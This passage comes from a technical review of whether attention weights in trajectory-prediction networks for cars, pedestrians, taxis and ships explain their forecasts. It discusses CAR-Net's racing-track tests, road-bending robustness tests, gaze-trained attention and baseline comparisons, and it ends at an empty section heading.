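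To decide which paths to retrieve, the predictor of Vivekanandan and colleagues still uses soft attention over the neighbours and the target's recent past. About 42 percent of the weight goes to neighbours, less than 8 percent to the target's own history, and around half to an empty slot that absorbs weight when the surroundings are uninformative. They interpret this to mean that the network relies mainly on neighbours for its first guess, but these are soft weights, with the usual uncertainties. Choosing one path out of 4,096 conveys at most 12 bits, but the network also adds the attention layer's results back in before the decoder. Much more information can therefore get through, so the retrieved paths are not a bottleneck.

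In the main version of the network, the retrieval step receives neither the lanes nor the traffic lights, which enter only at a later stage. It follows from this architecture, rather than from any attention weight, that a red light cannot have affected which stored paths the network picked, although it can still change how the decoder uses them.

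## Tests in scenes where the road explains the path

In ordinary traffic, it is hard to say what a correct attention map would highlight, because a car may slow down for a bend, a pedestrian or a red light, and the recording doesn't show which. *CAR-Net* (Sadeghian, Legros and colleagues, 2017) avoided much of this difficulty by testing its predictor on empty racing tracks, where the road accounts for most of what the car does. The model forecasts a path from the target's past positions and an overhead image of the scene, with no information about the motion of neighbours.

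### Why racing tracks

The curve ahead largely determines where a lone car on a track steers and how fast it goes. A pedestrian on a campus, by contrast, may stop because they meet a friend, which no picture of the ground would explain. *Efficient Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Racing via Formula-1 Data-Driven Initialization* (2026) relies on the link between track and path. Its network predicts the racing line at each point from the curvature and borders of the track ahead and the line just before that point.

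Sadeghian and colleagues collected aerial images of 250 real Formula One tracks, traced each road by hand, and used a physics simulation to compute the quickest way round. This gave more than 100,000 short trajectories, none of them recorded from real driving. They also generated 3,000 synthetic tracks with a simple racing simulator, and for each they computed both the quickest path and a path that follows the middle of the road at constant speed. The predictor received eight positions and forecast the next sixteen. None of the test tracks appeared in training, so memorising a track could not help.

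In this setup, the road determines the car's path, but not which inputs the network uses to forecast it. A car on the quickest path often swings wide and brakes before a bend, so its last eight positions already hint at the turn. A network could forecast the turn from those positions and make little use of the picture.

### Two ways of attending to a picture

A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, $A$. A recurrent network then produces the path one position at a time. It keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that summarises what it has processed so far. At each step it receives the latest position and a context vector, which the attention layers compute from $A$.

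What Sadeghian and colleagues call multi-source attention gives a weight to every place in the picture:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(W h_t + b), \qquad c^{\text{multi}}_{t+1} = A \cdot \alpha_{t+1},$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$. They describe the product as element by element. If so, the layer only rescales the features, and a place that looks dark on the map can still pass them on.

Single-source attention reads one local area. Sadeghian and colleagues adapted it from Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues (2015), in *DRAW*, who built it for a network that reads and draws images. It lays an $N \times N$ grid of Gaussian (bell-shaped) filters over the picture. From $h_t$, the network computes the grid's centre $(g_X, g_Y)$, the spacing $\delta$ between filters and their width $\sigma$. In the horizontal direction, filter $i$ then has its centre at

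$$\nu_X^i = g_X + (i - N/2 - 0.5)\,\delta$$

and gives column $a$ of the feature grid the weight

$$F_X[i,a] = \frac{1}{Z_X}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\nu_X^i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $Z_X$ makes the weights sum to one. The vertical direction works the same way. Each point of the grid returns a local average of the features:

$$c^{\text{single}}[i,j] = \sum_{a,b} F_X[i,a]\,F_Y[j,b]\,A[a,b].$$

Three filters in a row, centred on column 20 with a spacing of 4, sit at columns 16, 20 and 24. Wider spacing covers more of the picture in less detail, and a larger $\sigma$ blurs the result. Because the filters have no hard edges, no part of the picture is completely outside the window. A column $4\sigma$ from a filter's centre still gets about 0.03 percent of the weight at the centre.

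The full CAR-Net concatenates the two context vectors. Sadeghian and colleagues used both because useful cues may lie in one spot or be scattered across the scene.

### What the picture and the attention added

They compared the full network with four reduced versions. The table gives the ADE of each, as a distance in the image.

| Version | Formula One | Synthetic, quickest path | Synthetic, middle of road |
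|---|---|---|---|
| Past positions only | 21.2 | 5.84 | 10.4 |
| Whole picture, no attention | 20.8 | 5.62 | 9.71 |
| Multi-source attention | 18.9 | 5.30 | 7.35 |
| Single-source attention | 14.7 | 4.64 | 6.36 |
| Both (CAR-Net) | 13.3 | 3.58 | 5.0 |

On the Formula One tracks, adding the picture without attention lowered the error by only 2 percent. Multi-source attention lowered it by 11 percent, single-source attention by 31 percent and the two together by 37 percent. All four versions had the picture, so access to it alone does not explain the larger reductions. Sadeghian and colleagues suggest that the full set of features was too complex for the recurrent network to use. They think single-source attention did better because the relevant road usually lies close to the car.

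The size of these gains shows that attention was useful, but not why. A small window also gives the recurrent network far fewer numbers to process, which might help even if the window were not in the best place. The comparison doesn't include a version with the window at a fixed distance ahead of the car, which would have separated the effect of the window's position from that of the smaller input.

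The same versions ranked differently on the Stanford Drone Dataset. The full network had an ADE of 25.72 pixels, multi-source attention 27.38, single-source attention 29.20, and the version using only past positions 31.96. Single-source attention had a higher FDE than the version using only past positions, 63.27 pixels against 55.27. Cues on a campus are more scattered, which may be why a single window did worse.

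Sadeghian and colleagues then divided the test scenes into complex ones, with lawns, pavements and buildings likely to affect people's paths, and simple ones, such as open fields. In the complex scenes, CAR-Net's ADE was 24.32 pixels, against 31.31 for the version that used only past positions. In the simple scenes it was 30.92 against 30.48, so CAR-Net had no advantage. If CAR-Net did better in the complex scenes merely because it is a larger network, it should have done better in the simple ones too. However, CAR-Net has both the picture and attention, while the other version has neither, so the comparison is better evidence that CAR-Net uses the picture than that attention causes the improvement.

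The version without the picture has a higher error on the whole test set (31.96) than on either group, which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole set. Perhaps some scenes belonged to neither group. The discrepancy is small compared with the seven-pixel gap in the complex scenes.

CAR-Net's error was also nearly as low at campus locations that were new to it (26.93 pixels) as at ones similar to its training scenes (23.87 pixels), so it probably had not just memorised where people walk.

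### Where the attention fell

In Sadeghian and colleagues' sample forecasts, the attention fell on sensible places. On the racing tracks, CAR-Net's single-source grid covered a narrow stretch of road near the car, while the multi-source weights also covered the next curve. On the campus, the grid extended further ahead of the target.

The road explains the path in the racing data, so these maps can be compared with a known answer, which is rarely possible. But the comparison consists of selected pictures, with no count of how often the highlighted area contained the next bend. Such a count would also need a baseline, because the relevant road is nearly always just in front of the car, and a map that always highlighted that area would often look right whatever the picture contained.

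CAR-Net could learn something close to that spotlight because the formula for its multi-source weights, $\alpha_{t+1}$, contains $h_t$ but not the image features $A$. The same is true of the centre, spacing and width of the single-source grid. In most attention layers, by contrast, an object's own features affect its weight. Sadeghian and colleagues say they left the image features out of the multi-source weights because future images don't exist when the network makes its forecast, and because doing so saves computation without hurting performance. The first reason seems weak here, since the picture is static and the network uses its features at every step anyway.

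Suppose that two pictures of a track differ only in that a barrier blocks the road in one, and that the car's past positions are the same in both. Until features affected by the barrier enter the hidden state, $h_t$ is the same in both cases, so the attention maps are also the same. If the network always starts from the same state, its first map is the same for every scene.

The barrier can affect later attention maps, but only indirectly. If its location has an attention weight of 0.02, the multi-source context vector carries 2 percent of the change in that location's features. This alters the hidden state, which may shift the next set of weights towards the barrier or away from it. If the weight is 0.0001, the vector carries 200 times less of the change. The single-source grid can also carry information about the barrier, but only if the grid is already near it.

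When the barrier's features first reach the network, the network computes the barrier's weight without using them. The weight, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether the network has recognised the barrier or treats it as important. The map shows which places the network was drawing on at that step. Because only the barrier differs, a later difference between the two maps would prove that information about the barrier had reached the hidden state, though not that it had changed the predicted path.

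Machine translation offers some evidence about weights of this kind. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried the same formula for choosing which source words to draw on. The translations scored 18.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Two versions that also used the source words' vectors scored 18.6 and 17.3, so the formula was competitive. But its weights matched words with their translations less well, with an error rate of 0.39 on 508 sentence pairs with reference alignments, against 0.34 and 0.36 for versions that scored the words' content within a small window. Luong and colleagues concluded that the formula "does not learn good alignments", though the window may account for some of the difference in error rate.

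### Moving the attention by hand

In the most direct test of CAR-Net, Sadeghian and colleagues overrode the network's choice of where to place its attention. In one example on a synthetic track, the car's past motion suggested a path towards the top left, but they placed the attention on an irrelevant stretch of road that ran towards the top right. The predicted path then went towards the top right. They show similar results for another synthetic example and for a Formula One track.

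This is much stronger evidence than an attention map that looks sensible, because the forecast changed when the attended content changed and the car's past stayed the same. It also tests the predicted path, whereas Kim and Bansal's scene edits for the Attentional Bottleneck showed only that the attention moved. At least in these cases, CAR-Net's output depended on what the attention layers passed on, and that content could outweigh the car's past motion.

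Still, the evidence is a handful of pictures. Sadeghian and colleagues don't report how many examples they tried, how often the path turned or how closely its direction matched the road's. They also changed both the location of the attention and the road it fell on. Moving the attention to a stretch of road that ran in the original direction would have shown whether the path responds to the road's direction or merely to the attention being moved.

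Two further demonstrations support the view that CAR-Net uses the picture. Given a car's past positions off the road on a synthetic track, the network forecast a path that returned to the road. When it forecast 100 steps instead of 16, the path stayed on the track through several bends, which the first few positions could not have revealed. Neither demonstration tests whether the highlighted parts of the picture mattered more than the rest.

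Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, measured the effect of such an intervention in 50 synthetic lane-change scenes. They used Alpamayo-R1, a model that plans a car's own path from camera video and writes out its reasoning. In each scene, they picked one vehicle ahead and added up to 4 to the pre-softmax attention scores of the image patches covering it. Adding 4 multiplies a patch's weight relative to the unchanged patches by about 55, so a vehicle with 2 percent of the weight would end up with about 53 percent.

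At full strength, this moved the planned path by an average of 17 centimetres, and the largest sideways shift was about 1.4 metres. The effect grew steadily with the size of the boost and also depended on which layers were boosted. In a test on five scenes, boosting only the first eight layers moved the path by 2 centimetres, while boosting all 36 moved it by 68. Even a clear attention map from the early layers would therefore have been of little use for explaining the plan.

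Alpamayo-R1 samples its paths at random, and in a small check, two unaltered runs on the same scene differed by more than 3 metres on average. Prasad and colleagues could detect a shift of a few centimetres only because they used the same random numbers with and without the boost. CAR-Net doesn't have this problem because it outputs a single path.

The path tended to shift towards the boosted vehicle, but Prasad and colleagues do not conclude that the model responded to that vehicle in particular. They did not boost an equal number of patches showing another vehicle or empty background, and they call this the most important missing experiment. The CAR-Net test also lacks this control, but the path there matched the direction of the road, which makes it more likely that the model responded to the image content.

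### Bending the road

Another way to test whether a forecast depends on the road is to leave the attention alone and change the road. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this with three vehicle predictors and real scenes from Argoverse, the forerunner of Argoverse 2. They left the first five metres ahead of the car unchanged and bent the road beyond into a turn, a double turn or a series of ripples. Where necessary they slowed the car's past motion, so that a real driver could take the bend. For a curve of radius $R$, the limit is

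$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With their value of $\mu = 0.7$, a 20-metre radius allows about 12 metres per second.

On the original roads, the predictors' forecasts left the road in 1 or 2 percent of scenes. Bahari and colleagues then searched up to 60 versions of each scene and, for 63 to 82 percent of scenes, depending on the predictor, found a bend that made the forecast leave the road. These percentages are worst-case results because of that search. But a simple rule that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the road in virtually every case. Two of the three predictors, LaneGCN and WIMP, have attention layers for the road.

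*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on HPTR, a transformer in which vehicles attend to the map. HPTR's predicted paths left the road in 66 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent on the original scenes. The paper also introduced a version of HPTR that builds each path between the left and right edges of the road. Its paths left the road in only 1 percent of cases, an improvement that comes from restricting the output rather than from better attention.

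Bahari and colleagues found that, in most of the training examples, the car's past motion was enough to forecast its future. They suggest that the predictors had therefore learned to rely on past motion and make little use of the road. An off-road forecast doesn't prove this, since a network might use the road but handle an unfamiliar shape badly. If they are right, though, the racing tracks are an unusually favourable setting, because a network trained on them has to use the road to forecast well, which is often not true of one trained on ordinary traffic.

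### Accuracy, place and explanation

Sadeghian and colleagues conclude from their attention maps that CAR-Net "leverages relevant scene semantic features". This combines three claims that need different evidence.

The ablation on the racing tracks is good evidence that attention improves accuracy averaged over many forecasts. But accuracy is a poor guide to what a network uses. For example, when Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of ordinary and bent roads, its ADE and FDE on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 and 2.98 metres, but the share of altered scenes in which its forecast left the road fell from 66 to 46 percent.

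Racing tracks make it possible to test whether an attention map highlights the relevant place, because that place is known. In the published examples, it does. However, this test judges relevance by a place's effect on the car's path, which may differ from its effect on the network's output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez draw a similar distinction when they call attention a correlational rather than a causal indication of relevance.

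The strongest claim is that attention explains a particular prediction, and neither good accuracy nor a sensible map establishes it. For example, a car might swing right and brake before a left-hand bend. The map highlights the bend, and the network correctly predicts a left turn. One could test whether the bend mattered by straightening the road in the picture, keeping the past positions the same and running the network again. If the predicted path still turned left, the network had forecast the turn from the car's motion, even though the map highlighted the true cause of the turn. If the path went straight, the picture of the bend mattered. Changing an equally large part of the picture that the map highlighted less would then show whether the map had ranked the two parts correctly.

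## What published attention maps show about neighbours, roads and past moments

Most published attention maps come from ordinary crowds and traffic, where nobody knows for certain what shaped the path, unlike on CAR-Net's racing tracks. Researchers usually pick a few scenes, draw the weights over them and judge whether the result makes sense.

### Neighbours

Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) argued in *Social Attention* that the neighbour who matters most is often not the nearest one. Suppose two people approach each other from opposite ends of a long hallway. If both walk, neither has to react for a while, but if one runs, the other adjusts while the runner is still far away. Someone walking alongside may be very close but hardly matter. The paper's pedestrian predictor therefore gives a soft attention weight to everyone in the scene, however far away.

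They plotted the weights in six scenes, drawing a circle around each neighbour with a radius proportional to the weight. They considered three of the maps right:

- A moving pedestrian close by had more weight than others far away.
- A moving pedestrian further away had more weight than people standing nearby.
- Several moving pedestrians had equal weights, and all were too far away to matter.

They considered the weights in the other three scenes wrong. In two of these, the model gave a high weight to a distant person who could not have affected the target and ignored people nearby. One of those distant people was standing still. In the last scene, three moving pedestrians had equal weights although one clearly mattered more. Vemula and colleagues left the causes of these errors to future work.

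So the weights don't simply follow distance. But only three of the six maps favoured someone distant over someone nearby, and Vemula and colleagues judged two of those three wrong. They judged the maps by their own view of each scene, which tests only whether the weights look plausible. The forecast may still have depended on the distant person standing still.

The formula for the scores also affects how selective these maps look. With $m$ neighbours and vectors of length $d$, the score is

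$$\text{score} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}\,\langle q, k_i\rangle, \qquad d = 64,$$

where $\langle q, k_i\rangle$ measures how well neighbour $i$ matches the target's query. Suppose one neighbour's match exceeds another's by 1. With 4 neighbours, the better match gets about 1.6 times the weight of the other. With 24 neighbours, it gets about 20 times the weight. A map of a crowd can therefore look more decisive than a map of a quiet street even if the network distinguishes the neighbours equally well in both.

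Vemula and colleagues also cite their model's forecasts at a hotel entrance, one of the ETH-UCY scenes, where many people stand still. Its ADE there was 0.29 metres, against 0.42 for Social LSTM, an older predictor that considers only people nearby. They attribute the gain to their model giving no importance to people standing still, but one of their own failure scenes is a counterexample. A network that ignored neighbours altogether scored 0.35, so much of the gain over Social LSTM was possible without attention to neighbours.

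In *SoPhie*, Sadeghian, Kosaraju and colleagues (2018) combined attention to people with attention to an image of the scene, and called the predictor "interpretable". The two sets of weights may indicate which person and which place the network drew on, but they can't show whether people or places mattered more. If each set sums to one, the top neighbour might get 0.5 and the top place 0.02 merely because there are five neighbours and several hundred places.

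The more recent *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (Demmler, Tamke and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that represents the scene as a graph. The nodes are lanes and each agent's position at each moment, and the links between them have attention weights. The paper shows one scene, in which a car waits for two pedestrians to cross. The slower pedestrian, who is directly in the car's path and will clear it last, has the highest weight. In the most confident forecast, the car waits and then accelerates slowly, as it did in reality. Demmler and colleagues write that they can "verify that the car is paying attention to the pedestrians", and that the weight indicates that the forecast takes the slower one into account.

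The map fits that explanation, but a predictor that extends the car's own recent motion would also forecast a low speed, since a car that has been standing still can't be going fast a moment later. When Demmler and colleagues removed all direct links between agents and retrained the network, the error on the Argoverse 2 test set (minFDE plus a penalty for low confidence in the best path) rose only from 2.23 to 2.27. This doesn't prove that the pedestrians were irrelevant in the scene the paper shows, because an average over many scenes can hide a few where neighbours matter a great deal, and agents could still affect one another through the lane nodes.

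### Roads and places

In *ProphNet*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2023) plotted one vehicle's attention weights over the surrounding agents and pieces of road at an intersection. Agents ahead and to the side had more weight than agents behind. Roads ahead, including the left and right turns the vehicle might take, had more weight than other roads. They describe this as "reasonably alike how humans attend" at an intersection, though they did not measure where any human looked.

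ProphNet's design limits what this map can explain. One part of the network proposes future paths from the target's own history alone. Another part applies attention to the whole scene and computes likely endpoints. The network then adds the two results together:

$$E = E_{\text{proposal}} + E_{\text{anchor}}.$$

The map concerns only the second term. Adding the scene clearly improves ProphNet's accuracy. On Argoverse 2, the final error of the top-ranked path fell from 9.06 metres with only the target's history to 5.62 metres with the scene as well. But that comparison adds neighbours and roads at the same time, so it can't confirm that the agents and lanes ahead caused the improvement.

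*Graph2Kernel Grid-LSTM* (Haddad and Lam, 2020), which predicts pedestrians' paths, divides a surveillance camera's view into regions and shows three snapshots of the attention weights. In one, a shop entrance and a walkway stand out. In another, the highest weight falls on a region that the pedestrian later crosses, which Haddad and Lam say "proves" that their model recognises where people will go. A single frame can't prove this, particularly as people often walk through the same few regions. The third snapshot shows a failure. The simplest version of the model, which had no attention over regions or neighbours, was also about as accurate as the version that produced the shop entrance map. Its average ADE was 0.43 metres against 0.41, and its FDE was 0.92 against 0.94.

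Liang and Zhao (2021) came closer to testing their attention maps against a simple rule. Their model, *NetTraj*, forecasts which roads a taxi will take across a city. For each intersection on the route, a spatial attention layer weights the adjacent intersections. Liang and Zhao plotted these weights for two trips in Shanghai, and one adjacent intersection usually had most of the weight. They also mapped how often vehicles drove from each intersection to the next. Most of the intersections that stood out on the attention map also stood out on this one.

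Liang and Zhao suggest that the remaining differences arise because the weights vary with driving direction and with context, such as the weather. Their formula appears to rule this out. The score of an adjacent intersection $n'$ is a linear function of three vectors, for the current intersection $n$, the adjacent one and the driving direction $r$:

$$s_{nn'} = w_1\cdot v_n + w_2\cdot v_{n'} + w_3\cdot v_r .$$

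The terms for $n$ and $r$ are the same for every adjacent intersection, so they cancel in the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. Weather, time of day and the driver's identity enter the network only later. Unless the code contains a step that the formula leaves out, every taxi that passes through an intersection gets the same spatial weights there, whatever direction it came from. The map may then describe the road network quite well, but it can't explain why forecasts differ from one taxi to another.

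### Past moments

A map of temporal attention is usually a grid, with past moments along one side and predicted steps along the other. For each predicted step, the grid shows how the weights, which sum to one, are spread over the past moments. With twelve past moments, equal weights would be about 0.08 each, so a weight of 0.1 means very little. A past moment with a high weight for every predicted step appears as a bright band across the grid.

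Mixing affects these maps too. In a recurrent network that processes the past in order, the vector for the latest position also contains information from earlier ones. The forecast may therefore depend on something much earlier even when that vector gets a high weight.

Liang and Zhao drew such grids for the same two taxi trips. Recent road segments generally had more weight than older ones, and the temporal weights were more even than the spatial ones. Part of that difference may come from how many segments share the weight. On average, about two and a half road segments leave each intersection, so equal spatial weights would be around 0.4, while the temporal layer divides its weight among ten segments, so equal temporal weights would be 0.1.

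They also noticed that a given past segment had almost the same weight for each of the five predicted steps, and interpreted this as a finding about the segment's influence. But the temporal score has the same linear form as the spatial one, so the terms for the current state of the forecast cancel here too. The ratio between two past segments' weights is therefore the same for every predicted step that uses both, and most of the pattern follows from the formula, regardless of how the taxis moved.

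Liang and Zhao have better evidence that recent segments matter. They compared versions of NetTraj with different input lengths. The network correctly predicted 62.8 percent of future segments from only the last two segments and 65.8 percent from the last ten, so most of the useful information is in the last two. This supports the general interpretation of the maps, though a network that receives ten segments might use them differently from one that receives two.

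Capobianco, Millefiori and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Methods for Vessel Trajectory Prediction based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, used temporal attention to forecast the paths of tankers in Danish waters. Their network receives twelve positions, fifteen minutes apart, and predicts the next twelve. They trained one version with the ship's destination as an extra input and one without. They plotted both versions' attention weights for one voyage at four consecutive moments, two before the ship turned at a junction of shipping routes and two after.

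Before the turn, the version without the destination put most weight on the latest position for the first predicted steps and spread its weight almost evenly for later steps. It predicted the wrong branch, with errors of 30 and 35 nautical miles after three hours. The version with the destination put more weight on the last five positions and was about 1 nautical mile off. Once the input included the turn, both versions put more weight on the positions where the ship had turned, and both forecasts were good. As the turn moved further into the past, the bright band in the attention map moved with it.

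The moving band shows that the weights responded to an event in the ship's path and not just to how recent each position was. However, the maps leave out the destination, which probably made the difference before the turn, because it goes straight to the decoder and has no attention weight. Someone who compared only the two sets of maps might conclude that the better forecast came from using five recent positions instead of one, when the destination had already identified which branch the ship would take.

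The decoder also receives the ship's last position directly, and a summary of the whole input. When Capobianco and colleagues replaced attention with a plain average over the past, the mean error at three hours rose only slightly, from 3.66 to 3.84 nautical miles when the model wasn't given the destination and from 1.73 to 1.77 when it was.

### What a few chosen examples can establish

The number of examples in these studies is small, and a simple rule would produce many of the same patterns.

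| Study | Weights over | Examples shown | A simple rule that fits much of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemula and colleagues | Pedestrians | Six scenes | Nearest moving person, in two of the three maps judged right |
| Demmler and colleagues | Agents around a waiting car | One scene | Directly ahead |
| Wang and colleagues | Agents and roads | One intersection | Ahead |
| Haddad and Lam | Regions of a street | Three snapshots | Where people usually walk |
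| Liang and Zhao | Adjacent intersections | Two trips | Most common turn |
| Liang and Zhao | Past road segments | The same two trips | Latest |
| Capobianco and colleagues | Past ship positions | One voyage at four moments | Latest, or the last turn |

Researchers generally choose these examples by hand, and a reader can't tell how many less convincing maps they left out. The number of examples can also mislead. The four moments in the tanker's voyage are closer to one example than four, because each shares eleven of its twelve input positions with the next.

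Researchers who publish attention maps rarely say in advance what would count as a failure. Weight on a nearby pedestrian can be read as a response to a collision risk, weight on a distant one as anticipation, and even weights as a sign that nobody matters much. Because almost any map can be explained this way, a sensible-looking one is weak evidence. Vemula and colleagues deserve credit for publishing as many failures as successes, but they too had no rule for telling the two apart.

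Among more recent studies, Chen and colleagues (2025) and Vivekanandan and colleagues (2026) still treat attention weights as showing what the model relies on, whereas Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) checked the weights by removing objects across a large set of scenes. These studies show that researchers can examine attention on a much larger scale than a handful of pictures, but three studies are too few to show that the field's habits have changed.

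### A fairer check

A fairer check would compare the weights with simple rules over a whole test set. The researchers would first decide how to merge heads and layers, and write down rules such as "the highest weight goes to the nearest neighbour", "to the neighbour most directly ahead", or "to the neighbour whose closest approach comes soonest if everyone keeps walking at the same speed". They would then count how often the top weight agrees with each rule, and how often it would agree by chance. The comparison with chance is needed because if ten of twelve neighbours are ahead of a car, even equal weights put 83 percent of the total weight on neighbours ahead.

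The most informative scenes are those where the two rules pick different neighbours. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scenes, and the top weight falls on the nearest neighbour in 700 of them and on the neighbour who will come closest soonest in 720. Both totals are high mainly because the rules pick the same person in 600 scenes, and the top weight falls on that person in 560 of them. In the other 400 scenes, it falls on the nearest neighbour 140 times, on the one on course to come closest 160 times, and on someone else 100 times. This is hardly evidence that the network has learned to anticipate collisions, although it would be easy to pick six convincing examples from those 160 scenes.

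Looking only at the top weight discards information, so the check should also compare the full sets of weights. If $\alpha_i$ are the network's weights and $r_i$ are weights computed from a rule, then

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert \alpha_i - r_i\rvert$$

is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one set into the other. For network weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and rule weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $D$ is 0.17. Repeating the comparison on several copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, would show which patterns are stable.

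If a rule reproduces the weights almost perfectly, an engineer learns little from the map beyond what measuring distances would show. If no rule does, the network may have learned something subtler, or the weights may be partly arbitrary. In either case, the check doesn't show whether the forecast depends on the weights.

Attention maps are still useful for choosing what to change in a scene when testing the forecast. The distant, motionless pedestrian in Vemula and colleagues' failure scene and the slower pedestrian in front of the waiting car are obvious candidates for removal. An engineer could also keep the tanker's past the same, switch its destination and see whether the attention weights and the predicted path both change.

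Attention maps can also expose gross faults, and a single example may be enough to reveal one. If the weights change when the same neighbours are listed in a different order, or stay exactly the same in every scene, there may be a bug or, as NetTraj's formula suggests, a design that can't do what its makers intended. Heavy weight on an empty slot that only pads the input to a fixed length is another warning sign. An engineer who finds any of these has good reason to inspect the code, even before knowing whether the fault affects any forecast.

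## Comparing attention with human gaze, labels and judgement

Researchers who judge attention maps by eye can choose the scenes and decide afterwards what counts as a success. A few studies instead score attention over a whole dataset against an outside standard, such as a label for the object a person uses, a recording of where people looked, or a formula for which road users matter.

### A label for the object a person uses

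Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *HUMOF*, forecast how a person's whole body will move from the person's recent poses, the movements of anyone nearby and a 3D point cloud of the surroundings. Their network samples 1,000 points within 2.5 metres of the person and condenses them into fewer scene elements, each representing a cluster of points. Attention layers then weight these elements.

They checked the weights on *HUMANISE* (2022), a dataset of synthetic movements, each labelled with the object the person interacts with, such as a bed they lie down on. For each sample, they took the three elements with the highest average attention and counted a success if any of them belonged to the labelled object. The success rate was 83.85 percent, compared with a chance rate of 10.56 percent, which they calculated as the average of three divided by the number of objects. They conclude that the network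 "learns to focus on relevant objects".

The chance rate is probably too low, because it counts objects while the network picks clusters of points, and a bed can supply many clusters. If the labelled object supplies a share $p$ of the elements, three random picks include it with a probability of about

$$1 - (1-p)^3 .$$

This is 27 percent for $p = 0.1$ and 66 percent for $p = 0.3$. Random picks would match the network's score only if the object supplied about 46 percent of the elements, so the network probably beats chance, but by an unknown margin.

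Always choosing the object nearest to the person would be a stronger baseline. Of the roughly 19,600 sequences in HUMANISE, 3,463 show someone standing up, often from the object that the label names. Another 7,921 show someone sitting or lying down, and each forecast covers only one second, so these people are usually close to the object already. The network's inputs also make closeness easy to detect, because they include the distance from each point to each of the person's joints, converted to a score that falls from 1 at the joint to less than 0.00001 at one metre.

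If the nearest-object rule also scored about 84 percent, the attention weights might reflect little more than distance. The walking sequences would test this best, because people may pass other furniture on their way.

Visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a photograph, shows why the choice of baseline matters. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) compared attention maps with the regions people chose to look at. The most accurate network's maps had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the human ones. Maps of what generally catches the eye, made without using the question, reached 0.49. Much of this agreement came from people's tendency to look near the centre of a picture, and the correlation became poor once the researchers controlled for it. A comparison with random maps alone would not have shown that the network scored below maps made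 without the question, or that the tendency to look near the centre could raise a score so much.

Even a perfect score on HUMANISE would show only that attention falls on the object that mattered to the person. Sun and colleagues have separate evidence that the forecasts use the scene as a whole. On another dataset, the full network had an average path error of 174.6 millimetres, against 183.7 for a version without the scene elements. This comparison doesn't test whether the most-attended object was responsible for the lower error.

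### Training attention on gaze

In *AVGCN*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a pedestrian predictor's attention to match where people look. Volunteers viewed a crowd from above and steered a virtual pedestrian through it while the researchers recorded their gaze. The people in the crowd followed real paths from the predictor's training data.

To turn gaze into target weights, Liu and colleagues took the gaze points from a 0.2-second window at the last observed moment. They placed a bell-shaped curve on each point, measured its height at every pedestrian's position $x_j$, and scaled the heights so that they summed to one. With a single gaze point $g$, the target weight for pedestrian $j$ is

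$$a^*_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_j - g\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-\lVert x_k - g\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)} .$$

Suppose three pedestrians are 0.5, 1 and 2 metres from the gaze point. With $\sigma = 1$ metre, their target weights are 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08. With $\sigma = 0.5$, they are 0.82, 0.18 and almost zero.

Liu and colleagues expected people to concentrate on a smaller area in a dense crowd, so they had the network estimate $\sigma$. Gaze therefore doesn't completely determine the target. The network can reduce the disagreement between its attention weights and the target by changing the weights or by estimating a $\sigma$ that brings the target closer to them. A very large $\sigma$ would make all the target weights nearly equal.

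The attention network also predicts the target agent's position and velocity at the next time step, $s$. Its training minimises

$$L = \lVert s - \hat{s}\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j a_j \ln\frac{a_j}{a^*_j},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the prediction, $a_j$ are the network's weights and $\beta = 0.5$. The second term is the attention loss, which is zero when the weights match the target. Adding it lowered the average prediction error from 0.092 to 0.085, or 7.6 percent. The error fell in four of the five ETH-UCY scenes and rose slightly in the other.

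This 7.6 percent applies only to the next step, 0.4 seconds ahead. For full twelve-step paths, adding the gaze-trained weights to the predictor lowered the average ADE from 0.474 to 0.440 metres. But the baseline had no learned attention, so some of this gain may have come simply from weighting the neighbours.

The next-step comparison isolates the attention loss, but it can't show that the content of the human gaze caused the gain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the missing control for visual question answering in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They examined networks trained to make their answers more sensitive to the regions people consider relevant. On a test set whose common answers differed from those in training, one such method raised accuracy from 40.1 to 48.2 percent. Training towards the regions people considered irrelevant gave 48.0 percent,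 and towards random regions, 48.1 percent.

Shrestha and colleagues found that the extra training helped by weakening the network's reliance on common answers. Their method adjusted the sensitivity of the output rather than attention weights, and pedestrian predictors may not rely on common answers in the same way. Still, Liu and colleagues could have tested for a similar effect by training on gaze from randomly chosen other scenes. They could also have trained a version to put its attention weight on the nearest neighbour, which would have shown whether gaze adds anything to distance.

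It is also unclear whose attention the network should copy. The volunteers saw the crowd from above, but pedestrians can't see behind themselves, so Liu and colleagues removed the weight on anyone outside a 120-degree field of view. In one of their examples, however, the volunteer looked at two people close behind the virtual pedestrian and steered to avoid them, and the filter would remove the weight on both.

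Researchers still train models on human judgements of what matters. *FocusDrive* (2026) describes a system that plans a car's path and learns what to focus on from labels that people have reviewed.

### A formula for which road users matter

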